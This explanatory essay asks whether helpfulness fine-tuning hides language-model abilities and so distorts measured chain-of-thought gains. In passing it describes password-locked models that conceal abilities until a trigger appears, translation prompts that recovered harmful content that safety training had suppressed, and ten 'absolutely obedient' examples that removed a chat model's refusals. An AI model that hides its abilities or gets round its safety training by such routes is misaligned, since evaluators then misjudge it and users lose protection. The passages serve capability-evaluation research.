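# Whether helpfulness fine-tuning hides abilities that language models have, and what that does to measured reasoning gains

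## Base models, helpfulness training and chain of thought

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. To make an assistant, developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train a model to predict text, then train it to respond usefully to people. Researchers test its abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. They often compare the model's accuracy when it writes out its reasoning with its accuracy when it answers immediately, and many attribute the difference to the reasoning. This is justified only if each score reflects what the model can do under that condition. One hypothesis is that helpfulness training leaves some abilities intact but unused, so the scores understate what the model can do.

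### From predicting text to answering questions

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. In *Lecture 1* of a course on language-model training, Lambert puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. To produce text, the model generates one token, adds it to the input, and repeats.

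A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says such a model "does not answer you. It continues you." Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from it, also names Bush, but then gives the dates of his two terms and stops. In a side-by-side comparison in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a small base model treats an instruction, too, as a passage to complete.

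Helpfulness fine-tuning trains a base model further, on example answers and preference judgments, to make it a useful assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic method, which OpenAI used to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The team first had contractors write good responses to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point to three changes. The text now comes in pairs of instruction and response, special markers separate the user's words from the assistant's, and only errors on the response count. Because a successful response always follows the assistant marker in this data, the marker becomes a cue to produce one.

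Preference judgments came next. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In an illustration from Lambert, one response explains the blue sky by Rayleigh scattering and the other by "the atmosphere and stuff"; the annotator picks the first. The reward model gives each response a score r, and training fits the scores to the choices through the formula

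P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half.

The last step was reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert writes the quantity that training maximises as

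average reward − β × D(tuned model ‖ reference model).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(probability under the tuned model ÷ probability under the reference model) over the tuned model's own responses, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The reference is the model after training on the example answers. The penalty discourages large changes from that model, which is some reason to expect most of its abilities to survive. But the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so it does not ensure that any particular ability survives. Many developers now use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the model from the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

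Base models have changed since GPT-3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an open model family whose base version was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens of selected material. The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in that material to prepare the model for later training stages. The result is still a base model because it has only been trained to predict text, but some of that text already resembled an assistant's responses. A comparison between a recent base model and its assistant version therefore starts from a baseline with more exposure to assistant-like text than the same comparison would have in 2022.

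### Safety training and reasoning training

Two other kinds of training can also change a test score, and it is easy to blame helpfulness fine-tuning for what they do.

A model that declines a chemistry question may well be hiding knowledge, but the refusal comes from safety training, which teaches a model how to handle dangerous requests, and not from helpfulness fine-tuning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness at Anthropic. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The two goals conflicted so strongly that a preference model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. An audit of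 this dataset, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), found that three small models trained only on the helpfulness portion refused 0%, 1% and 1% of unsafe prompts. The number of refusals also depends partly on the training method. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compared training for refusals with training for the most useful response that is still safe. Human reviewers scored the second method slightly higher on safety (0.90 against 0.87) and far higher on helpfulness (a win rate of 0.53 against 0.30).

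Reasoning training is reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers to problems with checkable solutions. A program checks whether the number matches or the code passes its tests, without using human preferences. At first, this training used little compute compared with pretraining. Lambert estimates that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in 2025, took about 147,000 GPU hours of reasoning training, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Reasoning training's share of compute has grown considerably since.

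Olmo 3 shows how the kinds of training combine in practice. Ettinger and colleagues made three versions from one base model. The Think version writes long reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version replies briefly without it. The RL-Zero version went straight from the base model to reasoning training, with no helpfulness fine-tuning, so researchers can use it to study reasoning training by itself. The Instruct version doesn't isolate the effect of helpfulness fine-tuning, because its last stage was also reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Researchers who find a difference between a base model and a released assistant therefore still have to work out which training caused it.

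### Abilities that a test does not show

A latent capability is something a language model can do under some prompt, or after slight training, but does not do in the test at hand. Suppose a hotel receptionist grew up speaking Portuguese but greets every guest in English because the hotel asks for it. A guest listening at the desk would conclude that the receptionist speaks only English, but a question in Portuguese would correct the mistake. Elicitation is the attempt to bring out such abilities through prompts, sampling methods or light training. The British government's AI Security Institute treats it as a guard against underestimating a model. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes both careful prompts and access to external tools among the methods.

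An assistant model can score low on a test because the ability is absent, lost, or present but unused. The ability is absent if neither the base model nor the assistant shows it under any elicitation. It is lost if the base model had it and the assistant no longer does. It is present but unused if the right prompt or a little training brings it out of the assistant. Only this last case counts as hiding, and only there does a better test raise the score of the model as it stands.

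Fine-tuning can hide an ability without destroying it, at least when someone sets out to do so. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) fine-tuned models to conceal certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password. They found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the abilities fully without the password. They expect this method to be less reliable where good demonstrations are lacking, for instance where the model is better at the task than the people who would write them. Abilities can also be hidden unintentionally. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that people have repeatedly drawn latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. This evidence does not show that helpfulness fine-tuning hides abilities.

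### Direct answers, chains of thought and the gain between them

A direct answer is one that the model gives without writing any reasoning first. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the contrast well known with a short word problem, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more.

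When asked for a direct answer, the model gave 27, which is wrong. With a chain of thought, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and that 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Writing the steps changes the computation because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. After writing "3", the model only has to add 6. To answer directly, it has to do both operations before its first output token.

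Wei and colleagues got models to answer directly or reason in steps by changing only the prompt. One prompt contained example problems, usually eight, with bare answers, and the other contained the same problems with worked solutions. The chain-of-thought gain is the difference in percentage points between accuracy with a chain of thought and accuracy with direct answers. If a model solved 20 problems in 100 directly and 60 in 100 with written steps (invented figures), the gain would be 40 points. In their results, the gain depended heavily on the model and the task. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics word problems, more than doubled for the largest models. On problems that need a single operation, accuracy either barely changed or fell, and models well below about 100 billion parameters did not benefit.

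Chain-of-thought prompting is a form of elicitation. Nobody retrained the model between the answer 27 and the answer 9, so it already had the ability to solve the problem when it answered 27. The direct-answer score may also understate the model's ability, because a different prompt, still with no written steps, might have raised it.

### The hypothesis and its opposite

According to the hypothesis, helpfulness fine-tuning fails to bring out everything a model can do, so an assistant scores lower than the same network could. The reasoning gains researchers measure on that assistant would therefore be misleading. A commenter proposed this idea in 2023 to explain why GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, seemed to do better at mathematics when it wrote meaningless text before its answer. The commenter suggested that such text must be very rare in helpfulness data, so it might push the model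 back to habits from pretraining.

Showing that helpfulness fine-tuning distorts measured reasoning gains takes more evidence than showing that it hides abilities. If the hidden ability lowered both scores equally, the difference between them would still give the correct gain.

Many practitioners would say that helpfulness fine-tuning reveals abilities rather than hiding them. They consider it the most effective elicitation method known, because most base models follow instructions poorly and their abilities are hard to reach by any other route. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach much that was new. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more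 careful prompting than InstructGPT, the fine-tuned model, did. Their human judges preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included many examples. The judges rated overall quality, which doesn't show whether accuracy rose, but Bai and colleagues also report higher benchmark scores for their larger models after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

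Chan and colleagues give another reason to distrust base models as a baseline. Base models are trained to produce plausible text, which includes mistakes. A textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the error, and a base model that continues in the same way has not tried and failed to answer the question. On this argument, a base model's low score may reveal little about its abilities, and a high score need not reflect an effort to be right.

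Both views rest on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training selects a format for using them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that the hypothesis lacks precise definitions of its key terms, and cites critics who object that performance on many tasks keeps rising through long fine-tuning. Lambert, one of these critics, expects the elicitation picture to hold for light training but not for the heavy reinforcement learning in frontier models. Even if the picture is right, it does not settle the dispute, because a format that makes most abilities easy to reach could make a few harder to reach.

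The two views can both be true. The practitioners compare an assistant with its base model under ordinary prompts, whereas the hypothesis compares the assistant with the best that anyone could get out of the same network. Lambert describes a case that fits both views, in which the Allen Institute for AI redid the later training of its small model OLMoE, left most of the pretraining unchanged, and saw the average benchmark score rise from 35 to 48. Either the first assistant had left much of its ability unused or the second round taught something new, and the averages don't show which. The views do conflict over the 2023 explanation, which requires the base model's habits to be better than the assistant's on some mathematics problems, by enough to outweigh the base model's tendency to stray from the question.

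## How hidden ability distorts a measured chain-of-thought gain

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) collects chain-of-thought gains from more than 100 papers, adds new measurements on 20 datasets with 14 models, and concludes that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and logic. Hidden ability distorts such a gain when it lowers the score with a chain of thought and the score without one by different amounts.

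### Shortfalls and leaks

Let d be the accuracy a researcher measures with direct answers and c the accuracy with a chain of thought, both in per cent. Let d* and c* be the best accuracies the same model could reach in the two conditions, so that the true gain is c* − d*. The shortfall in each condition is the best score minus the measured one:

u_d = d* − d and u_c = c* − c.

Rearranging these and subtracting gives the measured gain:

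c − d = (c* − d*) + u_d − u_c.

The measured gain is the chain-of-thought score minus the direct-answer score, so it looks larger when a model scores below its ability on direct answers and smaller when it does so with a chain of thought.

This assumes that the model in the direct condition really does answer without written reasoning. Models often write some steps anyway, against instructions. Let l, the leak, be the accuracy that the direct condition gains from those steps. The measured direct score is then d* − u_d + l, and

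measured gain = (c* − d*) + u_d − u_c − l.

Models may still do a lot of reasoning in their responses when their thinking mode is off. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that four models averaged 83.78% on open-ended mathematics with thinking mode off, but 32.76% when the response had to open with the answer.

"Best" needs a limit, because enough further training could teach a model almost anything. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, aims to measure what is "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". For d* and c*, that means prompts, sampling methods and light training, with the same limits in both conditions. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, tuning just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained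 model and a fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* distinguishes eliciting an ability from teaching it by how much generalisable information the model learns in training. If the model already has the ability, a few bits from a single example can bring out much of it.

The researcher must also settle the method before checking the answers. Otherwise they could try prompt after prompt on each question until the model answered correctly, and d* would be close to 100 on any multiple-choice test. To avoid this, evaluators following METR's guidelines improve their methods on one set of tasks and take the score from another.

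Many things besides helpfulness fine-tuning can cause a shortfall. METR's list of "spurious" failures, which are easy to fix and unrelated to underlying ability, includes refusals on ethical grounds, badly formatted answers, and software bugs that cut off the instructions. A scoring program that cannot find the final answer in a long response also adds to u_c. In *Chains That See, Answers That Don't* (2026), one model's gain on a video benchmark was −2.01 points under a permissive scoring rule and +3.05 under a strict one. If fine-tuning destroys an ability rather than hiding it, d* or c* itself falls, so the true gain has changed and there is nothing to correct.

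### Four cases with the same true gain

Suppose a model could score 60% with direct answers and 85% with a chain of thought, a true gain of 25 points. The figures in the four cases below are invented, and the model has the same underlying ability in each.

| Direct shortfall u_d | Chain-of-thought shortfall u_c | Leak l | Measured direct score | Measured chain-of-thought score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
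| 20 | 5 | 0 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

If the direct-answer score is 20 points too low and the written-reasoning score is 5 points too low, a researcher would measure a 40-point gain from written reasoning when the true gain is 25. The extra 15 points come from the poor direct-answer test. Swapping the shortfalls cuts the measured gain to 10. If both scores are 15 points too low, the measured gain is correct, so a correct gain is no evidence that the test brought out all the model's ability.

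The leak also produces a gain of 10, but here the model reasons well under both prompts, so the comparison is closer to one between short and long reasoning than between reasoning and none. A researcher who saw only the gain of 10 could not tell a leak from a large chain-of-thought shortfall. Fixing the leak requires a stricter direct-answer test, while fixing the shortfall requires a better chain-of-thought prompt.

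The hypothesis that helpfulness fine-tuning hides ability implies only that at least one shortfall is above zero. The measured gain is too large only if u_d exceeds u_c + l. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to explain away reasoning gains therefore has to say which condition the training suppresses more, and by how much.

Fine-tuning could plausibly hide more ability in direct answers or in chains of thought. Example answers written for helpfulness tend to include explanations, so an assistant may have had little practice at answering a hard problem without one. Annotators may also prefer short responses, which would discourage the long working that some problems need. There are signs of unused ability in both cases. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told models to answer first and justify the answer afterwards, and accuracy rose in 84.62% of 117 settings, usually by a few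 points. For chains of thought, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a base model could already solve all 29 problems that reasoning training had seemed to fix, given 64 attempts at each. Neither study measures u_d − u_c for an ordinary assistant.

### Why the best scores stay unknown

A researcher can measure d and c but never d* or c*. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that success on a task proves that a model can do at least that much, but failure leaves open whether another method would have worked. Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell when elicitation is as good as it can be. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark's original test. With better tools and instructions, the same model exploited 71% on the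 first attempt.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts that there will always be some further way to raise a score, so there is no clear point at which to stop trying. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't describe the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. These papers are mostly concerned with dangerous abilities, where the problem is a single underestimated score. A chain-of-thought gain is the difference between two such scores. Because each score is only a lower bound on ability, the measured gain could be larger or smaller than the true one.

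In the first of the four cases, the researcher measures a direct score of 40 and a chain-of-thought score of 80. Suppose a better prompt then raises the direct score to 60, which completely removes the shortfall in that score. The measured gain drops from 40 to 20. It was 15 points too large and is now 5 points too small, because the chain-of-thought shortfall is still there. The researcher could not tell from these data that the estimate had fallen below the true gain.

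The only firm limits on the true gain come from the ends of the scale. After the improvement, d* lies between 60 and 100 and c* between 80 and 100, so the true gain lies between −20 and 40. Before the improvement, the range was −20 to 60. Better direct-answer elicitation can lower the top of this range, but only a better chain-of-thought score can raise the bottom. A leak makes even these limits unreliable. In the fourth case, the measured direct score is 70 although d* is 60, so the researcher would wrongly take 70 as a lower bound on d*.

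The bottom of the range should arguably be raised to zero, because a model that is free to write before answering could write something trivial and then answer much as it would have directly. In that case c* should not be far below d*, and a clearly negative measured gain points to a chain-of-thought shortfall or a leak. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) report such a case in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. On a film recommendation task, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 63% with direct answers and 53% with a chain of thought. Its direct answers were about one token long, which leaves hardly any room for a leak, so by this argument the chain-of-thought shortfall was at least about 10 points.

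Published results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K also show how much the set-up affects the measured gain. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured 9% accuracy without chain-of-thought and 85% with it, a gain of 76 points. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured 13.8% and 73.6% on 800 of the problems, a gain of about 60 points.

Most of the disagreement comes from the chain-of-thought scores. Unless Kurtulush's 800 problems were unusually hard, the chain-of-thought score on that test was at least about 11 points below what the model could do. The 5-point difference between the direct scores is harder to interpret. Kurtulush allowed up to 32 tokens for a direct answer, which is enough for a short calculation. The higher direct score could therefore be closer to what the model can do without chain of thought, or it could be inflated by some working within the answers.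 Subtracting the higher direct score from the higher chain-of-thought score gives a gain of about 71 points, which is an estimate, not a bound.

Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested how much further they could raise the models' scores on direct answers. For each question, they ran the model with a chain of thought and copied hidden states (the lists of numbers a network computes at each token) from that run into the direct-answer run, one at a time, checking whether each copy led to the correct answer. They used the states that led to correct answers and those that didn't to calculate a direction for the question, then turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt towards it before the model wrote anything. Across 25 tasks, this raised Llama's average direct score from 46% to 85%, and that of a second assistant, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 52% to 86%. The two models scored 69% and 77% with a chain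 of thought.

The 85% figure is not a fair estimate of d* for Llama, because the researchers used the correct answer to build each question's direction, which breaks the rule about settling the method first. If it were fair, direct answers would beat the chain of thought by 16 points, and Llama's measured 23-point gain would be almost meaningless. When the researchers averaged the directions over a task, Llama's accuracy fell back to 46%. A program they trained to predict the direction from the prompt alone did no better than ordinary direct answers.

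Some of the improvement also comes from the steered Llama writing out its reasoning. It wrote about 39 tokens per problem on GSM8K, including intermediate sums, but only about 3 on questions about true-or-false expressions. The experiment is good evidence that the network can produce many correct answers that the direct prompt does not bring out. It is still unknown how many of them anyone could get without the answer key, and nobody steered the chain-of-thought runs to see how far c* would rise.

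### Floors, ceilings and comparisons between models

Comparing the gains of two models adds a second set of shortfalls and a second leak. Even if all of these were zero, the scale would still be a problem because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A model that already scores 95% with direct answers can gain at most 5 points, however much the reasoning helps. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the practical floor is 25%, the score expected from guessing.

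If written steps multiplied the odds of a correct answer by eight for every model, a model that starts at 5% would rise to about 30%, one that starts at 50% to 89%, and one that starts at 90% to 99%. The gains would be 25, 39 and 9 points, even though the odds rise by the same factor each time. *Robustness of statistical methods* found the same pattern in simulations of two groups with a fixed underlying difference. The measured difference shrank towards zero as more scores piled up at one end of the scale.

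Kurtulush's results on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, show that the choice of scale can change which model appears to benefit more. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Direct answers | Chain of thought | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 63.3% | 58.6 | 61% | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 31.9% | 87.3% | 55.4 | 81% | 15 |

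Llama gains slightly more in points and far more in odds, but Qwen eliminates a larger share of its errors. None of these scales is correct for every purpose. Points suit someone who wants to know how many more problems a model will solve, and the share of errors eliminated suits someone who cares about the remaining mistakes. Researchers go wrong when they read a difference in points as a difference in how much the models rely on reasoning.

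Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with scores on memory tests. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that two influences can add up on one scale and appear to interact on another. This problem doesn't arise when one model's accuracy rises with a chain of thought and another's falls, because no rescaling that preserves the order of scores can make the two effects equal. Kurtulush found such a pair on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, where Qwen 2.5 32B gained 23.2 points and the 7B version lost 28.7. Shortfalls could still explain the contrast, and so could the test itself, since a direct answer on HumanEval is a whole function of up to 256 tokens.

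Rescaling the scores from an easy test cannot show how much a chain of thought would help on harder questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 94.5% directly and 95.2% with a chain of thought. Without a leak, its true gain on those questions can be at most 5.5 points. This limit is much tighter than a harder test would give, but only because the questions leave so little room for improvement. The same model gained 55 points on MATH.

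## How training could hide an ability, and how to tell hiding from loss

Researchers have proposed several ways in which fine-tuning could leave an ability in place but unused. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have removed the ability. These explanations differ on what should bring the ability back, so they can be tested. They also differ on whether direct answers or chains of thought should suffer more, which determines whether the measured gain from reasoning is too large or too small.

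### Four ways to hide an ability

Suppose a prompt lists five sentences, each followed by its own first word, and ends with the question "What is the capital of France?" Continuing the pattern means writing "What", but a model might answer the question instead and write "Paris". Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2023 that language models implicitly infer which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning makes them more likely to infer the tasks in the fine-tuning data. An assistant might therefore write "Paris" even though it can copy the first word.

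Some invented odds show how this could work. Suppose the base model treats the prompt as a pattern rather than a request at odds of 9 to 1, so it writes "What" 90% of the time. If fine-tuning multiplies the request side by 30, the odds become 9 to 30, and the assistant writes "What" only 23% of the time. If translating the prompt into a language that was rare in the fine-tuning data then divides the request side by 20, the odds become 9 to 1.5, and the assistant writes "What" 86% of the time.

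In a method Kotha and colleagues call conjugate prompting, the tester changes the prompt so that it requires the same ability but looks less like the fine-tuning data, runs the model, and reverses the change in the output. Translating prompts out of English recovered some of the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had suppressed. It also brought back harmful content that safety training had suppressed in ChatGPT, so testers can't tell from a successful recovery which kind of training was responsible. A failure is also hard to interpret, because translation can make the problem itself harder.

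If the model has only misread the task, some prompt should fix it. But fine-tuning could also hide an ability through a change that affects every prompt. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning typically leaves an ability intact and learns a minimal transformation on top of it, which they call a "wrapper". In one experiment they built a small network with a program for counting one letter and fine-tuned it to count another. They made the two counts differ by the same amount throughout the fine-tuning data. If every string has three more b's than a's, the network can go on counting a's and add three. This "add three" wrapper gives correct answers on the fine-tuning data and wrong ones on most other strings. Judged by its outputs alone, the network seems to have stopped counting a's.

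On this account, a small change inside the network should uncover the old ability, and Jain and colleagues found that it did. Deleting a few weights or neurons made a network resume its original task. A linear classifier could still recover the original network's answers from the fine-tuned network's internal states. A few steps of further training on some of the original data also revived the ability, which the researchers confirmed in a language model trained on short stories.

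These experiments mostly used tiny networks and artificial tasks. Jain and colleagues also limited their claim to fine-tuning at a low learning rate, often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, so it may not apply to long reinforcement learning. And they count an ability as present if a linear readout from any layer gives the right answer, which is a weaker standard than getting the right answer by prompting.

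*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that the link between a model's knowledge and a task mostly extends over only the first few tokens of a response, and recommends training that maintains it over 10 to 20 tokens. If so, prefilling, which means fixing the first words of the response and letting the model continue, should often be enough to reveal an ability that training has hidden.

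The assistant may also be imitating someone less able than the best author it could imitate. Pretraining text comes from people of very uneven ability. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model infers properties of the likely author from the text so far and continues accordingly. In one example, a character watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made the character a physicist, the model had them predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the character had never seen the demonstration, the model had them predict that the ball would land first, but then corrected them, so the right physics was available to it in both cases.

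Andreas also tested the idea on a small network trained on 10,000 invented documents. One kind of author believed one set of propositions, a second kind believed another set, and a third believed both. No document stated which kind of author wrote it. Halfway through a document, a linear classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Starting the network from the average state for the first kind of author made it write that kind's propositions 89% of the time.

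Helpfulness fine-tuning rewards text that a contractor would write or prefer, so an assistant may write like a careful generalist even where it could imitate a specialist. If so, a prompt that suggests a stronger author should raise its score. This kind of hiding would plausibly lower scores both for direct answers and for chains of thought, and much of the error would then cancel when one score is subtracted from the other to measure the reasoning gain.

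Training could also make bare answers an unfamiliar format, because the example answers used to train assistants tend to include explanations. The ability may still be there, because pretraining text includes quizzes and answer keys that put a short answer straight after a question. If so, a few examples of bare answers in the prompt, or light training on bare answers to easy questions, should raise the direct score and leave the chain-of-thought score about the same. Of the four accounts, this one most directly supports the claim that measured reasoning gains are too large, because it predicts a shortfall only in direct answers.

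### Forgetting that is not forgetting

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store what the model has already learned, so it can also overwrite an ability. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Relearning an overwritten ability should take about as long as learning it the first time, and retraining on part of the lost material should not restore the rest.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested that last prediction in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. They pretrained a network on statements about 100,000 of them, fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last round of training, its accuracy on questions about the first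 100,000 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the facts were gone, they took the network at various points in training, retrained it briefly on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so a network that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero on the unseen half. After this retraining, the network scored nearly 100% when taken from any point in the first 150 steps, and still 96% when taken from the end of the second task. This test was also stricter than the one that gave 10%, because it required the exact answer rather than only the first token.

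Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They say the network kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The changes to the weights fit this explanation. The first 150 steps of training on the new people moved the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that they were undoing that training. Later steps moved the weights in quite different directions. Zheng and colleagues trace the damage to the bottom layers of the network, nearest the input, whereas Jain and colleagues often found their wrappers in the later half. The two groups used different networks and tasks, so they could both be right, and the thin layer may not be in the same place in every case.

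Freezing the bottom layers while training on the second task helped only partly. Zheng and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried, none of which used stored old data, reached at most 22%. Even with freezing, the network retained much more of the old task than it showed without retraining.

Their experiment is the best evidence here that a score can collapse suddenly while nearly all the underlying knowledge remains. But it tested isolated facts after a narrow second round of training, so the result may not carry over to reasoning, which is a skill, or to helpfulness fine-tuning, which covers a wide range of tasks.

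### What a recovery can prove

If a new prompt raises a model's score without giving away the answers, the model already had the ability. A prompt with examples nearly meets this condition, but the model can learn a simple rule from the examples. Three examples could teach a model to reverse a word, for instance, but not to speak Hungarian.

Retraining can reach abilities that prompts can't, including those behind a wrapper, but the result is less certain. Quick recovery is evidence that an ability was hidden. If a hundred examples restore a skill that normally takes millions to learn, the model must already have had most of what it needed. But a hundred examples might also be enough to teach a simple skill from scratch.

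Two results from Zheng and colleagues differ in how well they separate hiding from loss. In the first, Llama 2 7B Chat, which had refused every harmful request on a test, was trained on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient. Its refusal rate fell to 0%, and ten examples of refusals then brought it back to about 99%. That recovery is very fast, but the same response is correct for every item on the test, so ten examples might be enough to teach it again from scratch. In the second, an assistant version of Llama 3 8B learned eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on some earlier tasks fell, occasionally to zero, then rebounded while it was training on later ones. Training on a different task is much less likely to have taught the missing skill, though real tasks overlap.

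Splitting the data in half doesn't solve the problem for reasoning, because a network trained on half of a set of multiplication problems can learn the method for the other half. A better control would be to give the same light training to a similar network that never had the ability. If that network learns much more slowly, that is evidence that the original network's ability was hidden rather than lost.

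An absent ability looks different from a hidden one. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen and Llama models a chess position and up to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. Both base and assistant versions scored 0%. The researchers then trained three of the models on 19,200 positions, but even with reinforcement learning, the models levelled off at solving 25–30% of chess puzzles. Chess programs rated at a good club player's level solve about two thirds. Changing the notation made no measurable difference. When both the base model and the assistant fail, and extensive training helps so little, the simplest explanation is that the ability is absent.

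If lighter efforts fail to recover an ability, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is lost. The examples may be poor, the training may be too short, or the prompt may still be in a form that keeps the model from using the ability. All these problems arose when people tried to find out why OpenAI's chat models played chess so badly.

### The chess case

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which convert the difference between two players into an expected result:

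expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400)).

A win counts 1 and a draw ½. A player 400 points ahead should score about 91% and a player 800 points ahead about 99%.

In 2023 the chat version of GPT-3.5 was very bad at chess because it kept making illegal moves. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* reports that it played much better with a different prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the model could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. When each message contained the full record of the game and asked only for the next move, the model played at roughly 1000 Elo. It checkmated the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish in 22 moves, though it attempted illegal moves on moves 33 and 20 against the next two levels. It also won a game with a deliberately bizarre opening, which it can't have copied from memory. There were only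 a few games, but they are enough to show that the conversational prompt hid some of the model's chess ability.

Then, in September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a single piece of text instead of taking turns with a user. Slatton (2023) estimated its strength at 1800 Elo. It beat a Stockfish level that Slatton put at 1700, lost respectably to one at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. GPT-4, an older but generally stronger chat model, had lost badly to a program that looked one move ahead, even when GPT-4 was given descriptions of the board and used a chain of thought. Slatton attributed the difference to chat training. Other players found the new model less consistent, and one who chose a quiet, unusual opening thought it played no better than the chat version.

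The chess comparison cannot isolate the effect of helpfulness fine-tuning, because both models were tuned. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) points out that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the model that could play, was itself instruction-tuned and not a base model, as the natural reading assumed. The two models also differed in format, training, and possibly data.

Carlini's experiments make it very unlikely that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, as many people suspected. After a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model replied with the same terrible move, as people often do when they play it for fun. Carlini also constructed absurd but legal sequences of moves that led to positions from real games. The model solved about half as many puzzles after these sequences as it did after the real games. An engine would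 choose its move from the position, regardless of how the game had reached it.

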